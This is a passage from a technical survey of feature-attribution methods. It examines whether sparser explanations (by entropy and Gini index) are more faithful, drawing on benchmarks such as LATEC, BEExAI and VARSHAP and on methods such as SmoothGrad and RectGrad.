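The right level of complexity therefore depends on the model. The exact attribution has an entropy of 0 for f(x) = 10x₁, 1.28 for the worked example and 1.39 for the equal-weight model. Lowering an attribution's entropy can improve it only if the entropy is above that of the exact attribution, which means the credit is spread too widely. Below that level, the credit is already too concentrated. Nobody knows the correct value for a real network, so effective complexity, a count that involves running the model,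 is more informative.

*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compares two kinds of heatmap for a network that recognizes hand signs. Grad-CAM++ produced compact maps that fit tightly around the fingers, while Grad-CAM's maps covered the whole hand and somewhat more. The paper uses Grad-CAM for its analysis because the network combines evidence from the whole hand, so the broader maps describe its behaviour more accurately. Some of the breadth may come from the method, though, because each cell of the 14 × 14 map covers 16 × 16 pixels, which is too coarse to separate the fingers.

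### Keeping the top features

The most common way to simplify an attribution is to keep the k largest values and set the rest to zero. On the worked example this gives:

| Features kept | Entropy | Gini index | Faithfulness correlation | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.28 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 3.5 |

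Every cut improves both complexity scores and worsens both faithfulness scores. The first two cuts barely change the correlation, so a researcher who relied on it might conclude that they barely affect faithfulness.

A percentile threshold does the same thing to a heatmap. Keeping only the top 5% of pixels guarantees a Gini index of at least 0.95 for any network, including an untrained one. *Keep the Faith* (2023) objects to the 95th-percentile threshold in the explanations of ProtoPNet, an image classifier that compares parts of an image with learned prototypes. ProtoPNet's designers chose that percentile heuristically, so the threshold suppresses features with nonzero attributions. The paper counts this as a violation of the Sensitivity axiom, which is unrelated to the stability measure of the same name. Such edits can remove most of a map's fidelity, as happened on one image with Gong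 and colleagues' sparsified saliency map.

LIME limits the number of features while it fits the explanation. Subhash and colleagues write its objective as

loss = infidelity + λ × complexity

where complexity can be the number of non-zero coefficients and λ sets the penalty for each one. With the infidelity values in the table above, λ = 0.1 keeps all four features, 0.5 keeps three, 2 keeps two and 3 keeps one. The model is the same every time, so the length of the explanation partly reflects the user's choice of λ. A fixed limit on the number of features has the same effect.

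Guided Backpropagation and deconvolution discard information by removing negative gradients at each layer on the way back through the network, which produces sharp maps. Subhash and colleagues cite several studies in which these maps were visually clean but unfaithful, while ordinary saliency maps were messier but more faithful. Training a network on different labels also changed the saliency maps much more than it changed the cleaner ones. These studies judged complexity by visual clarity, not by entropy or the Gini index. In Samek and colleagues' deletion test, however, deconvolution did better than gradient saliency, so the evidence on its faithfulness is mixed.

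### Sparsified smoothing

Some researchers sparsify attributions to make them more stable. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, wanted to guarantee that an attacker who slightly alters an image cannot move many pixels out of the top-ranked group. They started from SmoothGrad, but its guarantees were too weak to be useful, even with 8,192 noisy copies of each image instead of the usual 50.

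Sparsified SmoothGrad sets the largest values in each noisy copy's map to 1 and the rest to 0, then averages the maps. A pixel's final value is the share of copies in which it was in the top group. The method gave useful guarantees on ImageNet images. In attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier, a slightly relaxed version was much more robust than SmoothGrad and about as robust as a variant that squares the gradients before averaging.

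The user largely determines how sparse the result can be by choosing what fraction of pixels to keep. If each copy keeps the top 10% of pixels, every mask has a Gini index of exactly 0.90, and averaging masks of the same size cannot raise it. Robustness does not show that the result depends on the model either. A method that highlighted the same 10% of pixels in every image would be perfectly robust and have a Gini index of 0.90, but it would reveal nothing about the network.

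Levine and colleagues justify discarding the magnitudes by noting that people nearly always rescale saliency maps before showing them, which suggests that only the ranking matters. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses similar reasoning and also converts attributions to ones and zeros. Its definition keeps at least half of the pixels, so the Gini index of a "sparsified" map cannot exceed 0.50. Bhusal and colleagues measured a higher index, 0.61, for unedited Integrated Gradients maps on CIFAR-10. Setting the kept pixels to one removes the differences among them, which can lower the index more than the added zeros raise it.

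### Combining methods to lower complexity

Bhatt and colleagues set out to combine several attributions of the same prediction into one that was no more complex than any of them. A plain average does not guarantee this. In their example, the average of (−1, 0) and (0, 1) is (−0.5, 0.5), so the entropy rises from 0 to ln 2, or about 0.69.

The average may still be the most faithful of the three. For the model f(x) = x₂ − x₁ at the input (1, 1), the exact attribution is (−1, 1). The average has an infidelity of 0.25, while each of the simpler attributions has an infidelity of 0.5.

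Bhatt and colleagues propose two algorithms that avoid the increase in entropy:

- **Gradient-descent style.** Start from each attribution and move towards the average, one feature at a time, as long as each move lowers the complexity. Do the same from the average towards each attribution. Return the simplest result.
- **Region shrinking.** For every pair of attributions, find the simplest point on the straight line between them. Use these points as the new set of candidates, repeat for a fixed number of rounds and return the simplest candidate.

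Neither algorithm runs the model. Bhatt and colleagues explain that faithfulness is hard to define precisely and "even harder to aggregate".

Region shrinking can discard a correct explanation. Suppose one method returns the exact attribution for the worked example, (4, 3, 2, 1), and another gets two signs wrong and returns (4, 3, −2, −1). Both have an entropy of 1.28. The algorithm chooses the simplest point between them, (4, 3, 0, 0), which has an entropy of 0.68. Its infidelity is 1.25, which is better than the second method's 5 but worse than the exact attribution's 0.

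When two attributions agree on the sign of every feature, no weighted average of them is simpler than the simpler of the two. Region shrinking can therefore produce an attribution simpler than its inputs only by cancelling features whose signs the methods disagree on. Zero may be a sensible guess for those features if the disagreement is due to noise. The result also stays within the range of the original attributions, so it can be no further from the ideal attribution than the worst of them.

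Bhatt and colleagues illustrate the algorithms with one MNIST image, a handwritten 4:

| Attribution | Entropy | Equivalent number of equal pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest single method (DeepLIFT) | 3.688 | 40 |
| Weighted average | 3.685 | 40 |
| Gradient-descent style | 3.575 | 36 |
| Region shrinking | 3.208 | 25 |

They report no faithfulness score for the combined maps. The algorithms are designed so that the entropy cannot rise, and the example shows that they can lower it. But the example does not show whether the attribution that disappeared, about 15 pixels' worth, was noise.

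### When deleting small values helps

The best defence of these edits is that small values are often errors. Suppose a method reports a positive attribution g for a feature whose real effect is t. Keeping the value gives a squared error of (g − t)², and setting it to zero gives t². Zero has the smaller error exactly when t is less than half of g. If the method's errors average out to zero, the edit helps on average when the size of the real effect is smaller than the standard deviation of the errors.

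The errors must also be in the small values for dropping those values to reduce infidelity. If the model is f(x) = 4x₁ + 3x₂ and a noisy method returns (4, 1, 0, 2), keeping only the top two values keeps the error on x₄ and removes the real effect of x₂. The infidelity rises from 2 to 3.25.

Even when both conditions hold, the answer can depend on how many features the test removes at once. Suppose each of 1,000 pixels has a real effect of 0.01, and its attribution has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02. For a single pixel, setting the attribution to zero lowers the expected squared error from 0.0004 to 0.0001. For all 1,000 pixels together, it raises the expected squared error from 0.4 to 100, because the attribution errors mostly cancel while the real effects add up to 10. A cleaned heatmap could therefore do better in a test on single pixels and much worse in a test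 on large regions.

### A test with an irrelevant patch

In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) tested whether saliency maps contain noise and whether a threshold can remove it. They replaced the top left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with the same 10 × 10 patch of random pixels and trained a new network. The patch carried no information about the class, and accuracy hardly changed. Gradient saliency still gave the patch non-zero attributions.

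Kim and colleagues' conclusion that saliency maps can be untruthful goes a little too far, because a gradient is an exact derivative. If it is non-zero on the patch, a tiny change to the patch would change the output. The patch was irrelevant to the task, but training on one fixed patch did nothing to make the network insensitive to changes in it. The result is a stronger objection to reading gradients as contributions to the prediction. Kim and colleagues also caution that not all noise in saliency maps necessarily comes from irrelevant features.

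They attribute the noise to networks passing irrelevant features forward instead of filtering them out. During backpropagation, an irrelevant region may have a small gradient in the later layers, but repeated multiplication makes it grow towards the input. Some of the noise therefore ends up among the largest values in the final map, so a threshold on that map cannot remove it.

Kim and colleagues' method, Rectified Gradient (RectGrad), therefore applies a threshold at every layer. It multiplies each unit's activation by its gradient and passes the gradient back only if the product is above a chosen percentile for that layer. They compared RectGrad with other methods after thresholding those methods' final maps to a similar sparsity. Most of the thresholded maps still placed substantial attribution on the random patch, while RectGrad and DeepLIFT placed little there.

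They also ran ROAR and its counterpart KAR (Keep and Retrain), which removes the lowest-ranked pixels before retraining instead of the highest-ranked. Lower scores are better on both:

| Method | ROAR | KAR |
|---|---|---|
| RectGrad | 0.5385 | 0.3382 |
| Gradient times input | 0.5408 | 0.4176 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5428 | 0.4185 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.5504 | 0.4270 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.5519 | 0.3928 |
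| SmoothGrad | 0.5536 | 0.4444 |
| Random order | 0.5562 | 0.4438 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.5568 | 0.4455 |

RectGrad's lead was tiny on ROAR but clear on KAR, which suggests that it is particularly good at identifying pixels a network can do without. Gradient saliency did no better than a random order, even after the threshold made it sparse. The methods differed considerably in how informative their top pixels were, even at similar levels of sparsity.

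The comparison probably disadvantages rankings in general. In their visual comparison, Kim and colleagues kept the top 5% of pixels in the other methods' maps. If they used the same cut-off here, even the smallest fraction they removed, 10%, included pixels tied at zero, whose order is arbitrary. The table also lacks scores for the same maps without a threshold, so it doesn't show whether the threshold helped or harmed them. It supports removing noise inside the network, but not deleting small values from a finished map.

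RectGrad also does not determine how sparse a map should be. On photographs of a butterfly, threshold percentiles between 80 and 90 highlighted the insect together with flowers or grass, while percentiles above 95 left mainly the spots on its wings. Kim and colleagues suggest that the flowers may help the network identify the butterfly and that the spots may matter most. If both are true, the sparser map leaves out some of the evidence the network uses.

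Ordinary deletion tests can reward an explanation for scattering its pixels, a problem that retraining tests avoid. In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) found that deleting random pixels from ImageNet images lowered a network's output faster at first than deleting the pixels Grad-CAM ranked highest, because scattered deletions make an image look unnatural. Deleting random pixels within Grad-CAM's top region lowered the output faster than either approach alone. Breaking a compact region into scattered pixels could therefore improve an explanation's sparseness and deletion score without identifying anything more important.

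### Sparseness and changes to the network

Changing a network can also make its explanations sparser without a matching gain in fidelity. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* measured both properties while pruning a network. The Gini index rose for both gradient saliency and Integrated Gradients. Up to 20% pruning, gradient saliency also became more faithful on a removal test, but the results for Integrated Gradients changed little. Its maps became more faithful only with heavier pruning, after the gains in sparseness had levelled off.

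A model's designer can produce a more extreme case deliberately. Wang and Wang changed one weight in a sparse linear classifier of handwritten digits so that a corner pixel had the largest attribution for every class. This raised all the class scores equally, so accuracy stayed at 79.51%. Their target was the Pointing Game, which checks whether the top pixel lies on the object, and the score fell from 100% to 0%. They did not test a complexity metric, but the same change would improve one. Adding a fifth feature with an attribution of 100 to the worked example lowers its entropy from 1.28 to 0.42 and raises its Gini index from 0.25 to 0.73. If the feature adds the same 100 to every class score, it dominates the explanation but doesn't affect which class is predicted.

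Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, tested how metrics change when a network stops working properly. They added enough noise to ImageNet pictures or to a network's weights to change the predicted class, then compared the scores before and after. The Gini index fell in 65% of comparisons in one test and 40% in the other, so sparseness was a poor guide to whether the network was intact. Bhatt and colleagues' faithfulness correlation was no more reliable, falling in 47% and 55% of comparisons.

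Under very slight noise, the Gini index ranked attribution methods much more consistently than the faithfulness correlation did (agreement of about 0.87 versus 0.34). Hedström and colleagues treat this stability as a strength, and it does make results easier to reproduce. But the Gini index also avoids the main source of instability in faithfulness tests, because its formula leaves out the model's response to altered inputs. As Hedström and colleagues point out, consistent scores cannot establish that a metric measures what it is supposed to measure.

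## Whether sparser attributions score as more faithful

Studies that score many attribution methods on both sparsity and faithfulness have not found a consistent relationship between the two. The sparsest methods are sometimes among the most faithful and sometimes among the least, and the result can reverse when researchers use a different faithfulness metric.

### The rankings in LATEC

LATEC, a benchmark by Klein and colleagues, evaluates 17 attribution methods with eleven metrics for faithfulness, three for complexity and six for robustness to small changes in the input. The inputs are images, three-dimensional medical scans, and point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points in space. Each kind of input has three datasets and three networks. Some methods work only on some networks, which leaves 7,560 combinations of dataset, network, method and metric, with 50 scores for each.

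Raw scores from different metrics are not comparable, so Klein and colleagues ranked the methods on each metric, with 1 as the best. The table gives average ranks over the three complexity metrics and the eleven faithfulness metrics. Ranks go up to 17 for images and 14 for point clouds, where Grad-CAM and its variants are not included.

| Method | Complexity, images | Faithfulness, images | Complexity, point clouds | Faithfulness, point clouds |
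|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 1.0 | 12.5 | 5.3 | 9.4 |
| DeepLIFT | 2.0 | 7.5 | 1.3 | 5.8 |
| Gradient times input | 4.3 | 7.1 | 2.0 | 6.7 |
| LIME | 6.7 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 5.2 |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 7.0 | 4.8 | 6.3 | 8.2 |
| Gradient saliency | 12.3 | 10.7 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| Expected Gradients | 17.0 | 5.7 | 10.3 | 8.0 |

LRP scores well on simplicity but poorly on faithfulness. On images, it ranked first on all three complexity metrics, but only LIME and Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that uses only the model's outputs, had worse average faithfulness. LRP ranked first on one faithfulness metric and between 11th and 16th on the other ten. On point clouds, it had the worst average faithfulness of all 14 methods. Klein and colleagues' explanation is that LRP gives credit to very few features. This helps it on the complexity metrics but hurts it on the faithfulness metrics, because it leaves out features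 that matter.

Similarly, an LRP variant was the sparsest of 20 methods in Drichel and Meyer's study of malicious domain names but close to last on fidelity. In the 2015 test by Samek and colleagues, however, LRP was the best of three methods on both properties. The results may depend on the details of the method. Klein and colleagues had to change LRP's rules for Transformers, and they say the change biases LRP's results on those networks.

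DeepLIFT did well on both properties. On point clouds, it was the sparsest method and ranked third in average faithfulness. On images, it ranked second on complexity and in the upper half on faithfulness.

On images, Expected Gradients showed the opposite pattern to LRP, ranking last on every complexity metric but near the top for faithfulness. Its last place is surprising because LATEC ranks Integrated Gradients third on complexity, and Karimzadeh and colleagues found Gradient SHAP, which Klein and colleagues note is another name for Expected Gradients, slightly sparser than Integrated Gradients in their ResNet-50 test. The difference may come from the choice of baselines or from how LATEC prepared the maps.

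Overall, complexity and faithfulness look unrelated on images. Among the 14 methods other than Grad-CAM and its variants, the rank correlation between average complexity and average faithfulness is about 0. It rises to about 0.4 without LRP and Expected Gradients, and is about 0.5 on point clouds. With so few methods, even these higher values could easily arise by chance.

The results for medical scans are harder to use because three of the faithfulness metrics give the same ranking of all 17 methods, mostly in the order the results table lists them, which suggests an error. LRP again has low complexity, with an average rank of 1.7, but poor faithfulness, with an average rank of 12.3 on the other eight metrics.

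### How the answer depends on the faithfulness metric

Averaging eleven metrics hides large disagreements between them. These are some of the ranks for images on three of the faithfulness metrics:

| Method | Complexity (average) | ROAD | IROF | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 1.0 | 16 | 11 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT | 2.0 | 14 | 7 | 3 |
| Gradient times input | 4.3 | 15 | 8 | 4 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 4.7 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
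| LRP attention | 12.3 | 1 | 16 | 17 |
| Rollout attention | 15.7 | 2 | 15 | 15 |

(Sufficiency in LATEC checks whether inputs with similar explanations get the same prediction, which is not what the text metric of the same name measures.)

On ROAD, the five sparsest methods all ranked 12th or lower. The top six were the three variants of Grad-CAM and the three attention methods, which build a map from the weights that a Transformer uses to combine parts of its input. The order is nearly reversed on Sufficiency. Among the 14 methods other than the Grad-CAM variants, the rank correlation between sparseness and faithfulness is about −0.7 on ROAD and 0.6 on Sufficiency, even though the methods, networks and datasets were the same. Whether sparser methods appear more or less faithful therefore depends on which metric a researcher uses.

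Even similar faithfulness tests can rank the same methods very differently. ROAD and IROF both remove the parts of an image that an attribution ranks highest, ROAD by pixels and IROF by segments. The attention methods ranked 1st, 2nd and 6th on ROAD but 15th, 16th and 17th on IROF.

Klein and colleagues measured the disagreement by testing whether the metrics for one property ranked a method more consistently than random rankings would. For four methods, including DeepLIFT and gradient times input, they did so in only about 27% of cases. At the significance level used, 10% of cases would pass by chance.

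Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025), in *VARSHAP*, ranked eight versions of three methods on small datasets: images of digits with 64 pixels, measurements of wine, and records of patients with Parkinson's disease. They computed the faithfulness correlation twice. The second version carries the label "black", which suggests that it replaces removed features with zeros. Four of the eight sets of average ranks were:

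| Method | Gini index | Faithfulness correlation | Faithfulness correlation, "black" |
|---|---|---|---|
| VARSHAP, smallest perturbations | 2.00 | 2.50 | 4.75 |
| Kernel SHAP, baselines from the data | 4.11 | 2.13 | 6.63 |
| Kernel SHAP, baseline of zeros | 5.00 | 5.63 | 3.75 |
| LIME, middle sparsity setting | 7.11 | 6.38 | 3.25 |

Across all eight versions, the rank correlation between sparseness and faithfulness is about 0.8 on the first test and −0.6 on the second. Gajewski and colleagues do not comment on the reversal.

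The results for two versions of Kernel SHAP suggest a reason for this. The version that draws its baselines from the data did much better on the first test, and the version with a baseline of zeros did much better on the second. A method seems to score well when the test replaces missing features the same way the method does, so part of its apparent faithfulness would come from using the same kind of baseline as the test.

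VARSHAP's low complexity also comes from how it scales attributions. The method makes small random changes to an input, measures how much the model's output varies, and credits each feature with the variation that disappears when its value is fixed. For a linear model, this makes the size of an attribution proportional to the square of the feature's weight. In the worked example, with equal variation in every feature, this amounts to squaring the exact attributions, which raises the Gini index from 0.25 to 0.42 without changing the ranking. VARSHAP can therefore be sparser than SHAP without being better at finding the important features.

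### Tabular data

*BEExAI* (Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry, 2024) reports the beexai toolkit's own benchmark, which tested six attribution methods on 53 tabular datasets, with neural networks and with XGBoost, a model that combines many decision trees. LIME produced the sparsest attributions by Gini index on 73% of the datasets for neural networks and on all of them for XGBoost.

For neural networks, the most faithful method was Shapley value sampling, not LIME. Shapley value sampling estimates each feature's contribution by adding features in random orders. On each of four faithfulness metrics, it came first for more than 59% of the datasets, and no other method came first for more than 12%. Sithakoul and colleagues had expected LIME to be sparse because it explains the model with a sparse linear approximation, so the trade-off between sparsity and faithfulness is partly built into the method.

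They give full results for one dataset, in which a neural network predicts diamond prices from nine features. The second column below converts their entropy scores into an equivalent number of equally important features. This conversion assumes that they used the formula in the toolkit's code, which divides the entropy by nine.

| Method | Gini index | Equivalent features | Faithfulness correlation | Comprehensiveness | Infidelity (lower is better) |
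|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 | 2.1 | 0.73 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.48 | 5.7 | 0.78 | 0.086 | 0.107 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.48 | 5.7 | 0.88 | 0.110 | 0.102 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 5.9 | 0.84 | 0.105 | 0.100 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.44 | 6.3 | 0.30 | 0.077 | 0.098 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.44 | 6.3 | 0.77 | 0.103 | 0.102 |

LIME's explanations are about as concentrated as an attribution split equally between two features, while the other methods' explanations are about as concentrated as one split equally among six. This makes LIME somewhat less faithful than Shapley value sampling, but by less than one might expect from the difference in sparseness.

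Gradient saliency has the best infidelity and by far the worst faithfulness correlation, but most of the gaps between infidelity scores are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. For regression tasks such as this one, Sithakoul and colleagues also took absolute values of the attributions and of the changes in output, so a feature that lowers the price counts the same as one that raises it. This may have affected the scores.

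One comparison in the table does fit the argument from noise. Shapley value sampling and Kernel SHAP both estimate the same quantity, and Shapley value sampling is both sparser and more faithful. This also holds for XGBoost, where Shapley value sampling has a Gini index of 0.61 against 0.54 for Kernel SHAP, and a faithfulness correlation of 0.91 against 0.87. If Kernel SHAP has larger estimation errors, they would spread credit over irrelevant features and also lower the correlation.

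Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, also found a case where the two properties rise together. They compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its average and uses the change in output as that feature's attribution. They applied these methods to three kinds of model on 32 datasets and grouped the results by model accuracy.

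Feature ablation generally gave the sparsest attributions. In the group of most accurate models, on inputs that every model got wrong, its average entropy was 2.57, compared with 4.97 for LIME and 5.22 for Kernel SHAP. Attributions spread equally over about 13, 144 and 185 features would have these entropies. LIME was the sparsest method in the other benchmark. It probably ranked lower here because Pereira and colleagues fitted its linear model with ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients but rarely makes them zero.

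Feature ablation also scored by far the highest on the Faithfulness Estimate metric, which correlates attributions with the change in output when features are removed. On inputs that every model classified correctly, its averages for the accuracy groups ranged from 0.81 to 0.94, compared with 0.28 to 0.57 for Kernel SHAP and −0.08 to 0.28 for LIME.

This is a weak test of feature ablation, because feature ablation also computes attributions by removing a feature and measuring the change in output. If the metric and the method both replaced one feature at a time with the same values, the correlation would be exactly 1. Pereira and colleagues recognise the overlap and recommend a deletion test called Selectivity for a fairer comparison. On the same inputs, feature ablation had the best Selectivity in nine of the ten accuracy groups, but its lead was never more than 0.011 on a scale from 0 to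 1.

Noise may again account for some of the link. Pereira and colleagues used only 200 altered copies of each input to fit LIME and Kernel SHAP, even though one dataset had 1,776 features. That is too few examples to estimate so many coefficients reliably, and the errors would make an explanation both more complex and less faithful.

The number of features also complicates comparisons between datasets. Entropy had a correlation of 0.71 with the number of features, and the other metrics had weaker positive correlations. Complexity and faithfulness could therefore be correlated across datasets simply because both depend on the number of features.

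### A shared cause in climate maps

In *Finding the right XAI method*, Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) trained a fully connected network and a convolutional one to tell which decade a simulated map of annual temperature came from. The maps covered 1920 to 2080. To compare metrics, they converted every result into a skill score, which is 0 for a random attribution and 1 for a perfect score.

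Methods with sparser attributions were mostly also more faithful. On the fully connected network, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and LRP with a rule that counts both positive and negative evidence had the best faithfulness skill, up to about 0.6. They also had a better Gini index than plain gradients and SmoothGrad.

The three leading methods are not independent evidence, because Bommer and colleagues describe that form of LRP as theoretically equivalent to gradient times input. All three also multiply by the input, or by its distance from a baseline of zeros, which can improve both scores. The researchers had standardized the input maps, so a place with a near-average temperature has an input close to zero and gets almost no attribution, however sensitive the network is to it. This makes the attribution map sparser. Multiplying by the input also turns a measure of sensitivity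 into an estimate of contribution, which is what removal tests check. Both scores can therefore improve without either improvement causing the other.

Two forms of LRP were exceptions on the convolutional network. A composite form, which uses different rules for different layers, scored lower on complexity but also on faithfulness. A form that keeps only positive evidence did worse than the other input-multiplying methods on both measures.

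The choice of metric also mattered on the fully connected network, where plain gradients and their averaged variants had positive skill on ROAD but negative skill on the faithfulness correlation. Bommer and colleagues explain that the sign of a gradient shows whether increasing or decreasing a pixel would raise the output, but the correlation test sets each pixel to a fixed value that may be higher or lower than the original.

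Every method had low complexity skill when measured by entropy, which Bommer and colleagues attribute to the variability of climate data. The skill formula would produce low values even without that variability. Each map has 13,680 grid points, and random values spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have an entropy of about 9.33. An attribution shared equally by a tenth of the points would have an entropy of 7.22 and a skill of only 0.23. The same attribution would have a Gini index of 0.90, which would give a skill of 0.85.

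### Text explanations with similar complexity

Text explanations of similar complexity can be faithful in different ways. Sun and colleagues compared explanations that score single tokens (words or word fragments), pairs of tokens, and pairs of spans (longer phrases). They made 12 comparisons, one for each combination of two tasks (deciding whether one sentence follows from another and checking a claim against evidence), two language models, and three attribution techniques. They gave each explanation the same number of tokens for the faithfulness tests and cut the lists to the same length before computing entropy.

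Token and span explanations generally had similar entropy, and both were simpler than token pairs. Yet token explanations had the best comprehensiveness (how much the prediction changes when the top-ranked features are removed) in seven of the 12 comparisons, and token pairs had the best in the other five. Span explanations had the best sufficiency (how well the top-ranked features alone preserve the prediction) in seven, and token explanations in three.

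Sun and colleagues suggest that spans carry more coherent information but also include words that do not contribute to the prediction. Entropy cannot detect this difference, and it gives the worst score to token pairs, which were sometimes the most comprehensive.

Comparing techniques within one type of explanation gives a more favourable result for sparseness. For BERT, attention-based explanations had the lowest entropy, and among token explanations they were also the most comprehensive. For the other model, BART, no technique was consistently the simplest.

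### Changing one thing at a time

Besides sparseness, two attribution methods may differ in their baselines, how they treat signs, or what they measure, and any of these differences can change the faithfulness score. A better experiment would use one method and vary only how concentrated its output is.

In their LATEC benchmark, Klein and colleagues added SmoothGrad and a similar technique, VarGrad, to existing methods. SmoothGrad notably lowered complexity, making the maps sparser, but neither addition substantially improved faithfulness or robustness. The researchers point out that this contradicts earlier results by Hooker and colleagues.

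Another approach is to keep the method fixed and compare its attributions for different inputs. Mesgari and colleagues did this for their compactness metric and found no consistent correlation with either ROAD or a measure of how well the attribution matched the labelled object.

Compactness correlated with the Gini index, but the Gini index could still be related to ROAD even if compactness is not. If compactness has a correlation of 0.85 with the Gini index, the highest value in the study, and 0 with ROAD, the correlation between the Gini index and ROAD can be anywhere from −0.53 to 0.53.

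A correlation between sparseness and deletion scores across inputs would also be hard to interpret if one appeared. Even when every attribution is exactly right, attributions for predictions that depend on few features score better on both measures. For example, with four inputs of 1, the exact attribution has a scaled deletion area of 0.125 for f(x) = 10x₁ but 0.5 for a model that weights the features equally.

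### What removal tests reward

For a single prediction, tests such as pixel flipping, insertion, deletion and ROAD use only the order in which an attribution ranks the pixels, so concentration does not directly raise the score. A sparser method that does better on these tests must therefore rank the pixels better.

Removing single pixels can, however, put coarse maps at a disadvantage. A method that scores each pixel separately can pick out the most influential ones anywhere in the image, while a map enlarged from a 7 × 7 grid cannot distinguish the pixels within a cell. In *NObSP*, Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026) test a method that splits a network's prediction into a separate function for each feature. They report the Gini index for both tabular data and images, but the faithfulness correlation only for tabular data. For coarse image maps they delete whole regions instead, because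 removing single pixels does not match the maps' level of detail. They state that no single metric is "neutral across attribution families".

The bias can also work against sparse maps. In LATEC, Grad-CAM and its variants took the first three places on IROF and places three to five on ROAD. ROAD fills in removed pixels from their neighbours, which restores most of what was there when a pixel is isolated. Removing scattered pixels may therefore remove little information, whereas removing a solid region takes out the neighbours as well. On such a test, a sparse map could score badly because of where its pixels lie, even if it had correctly identified the most important ones.
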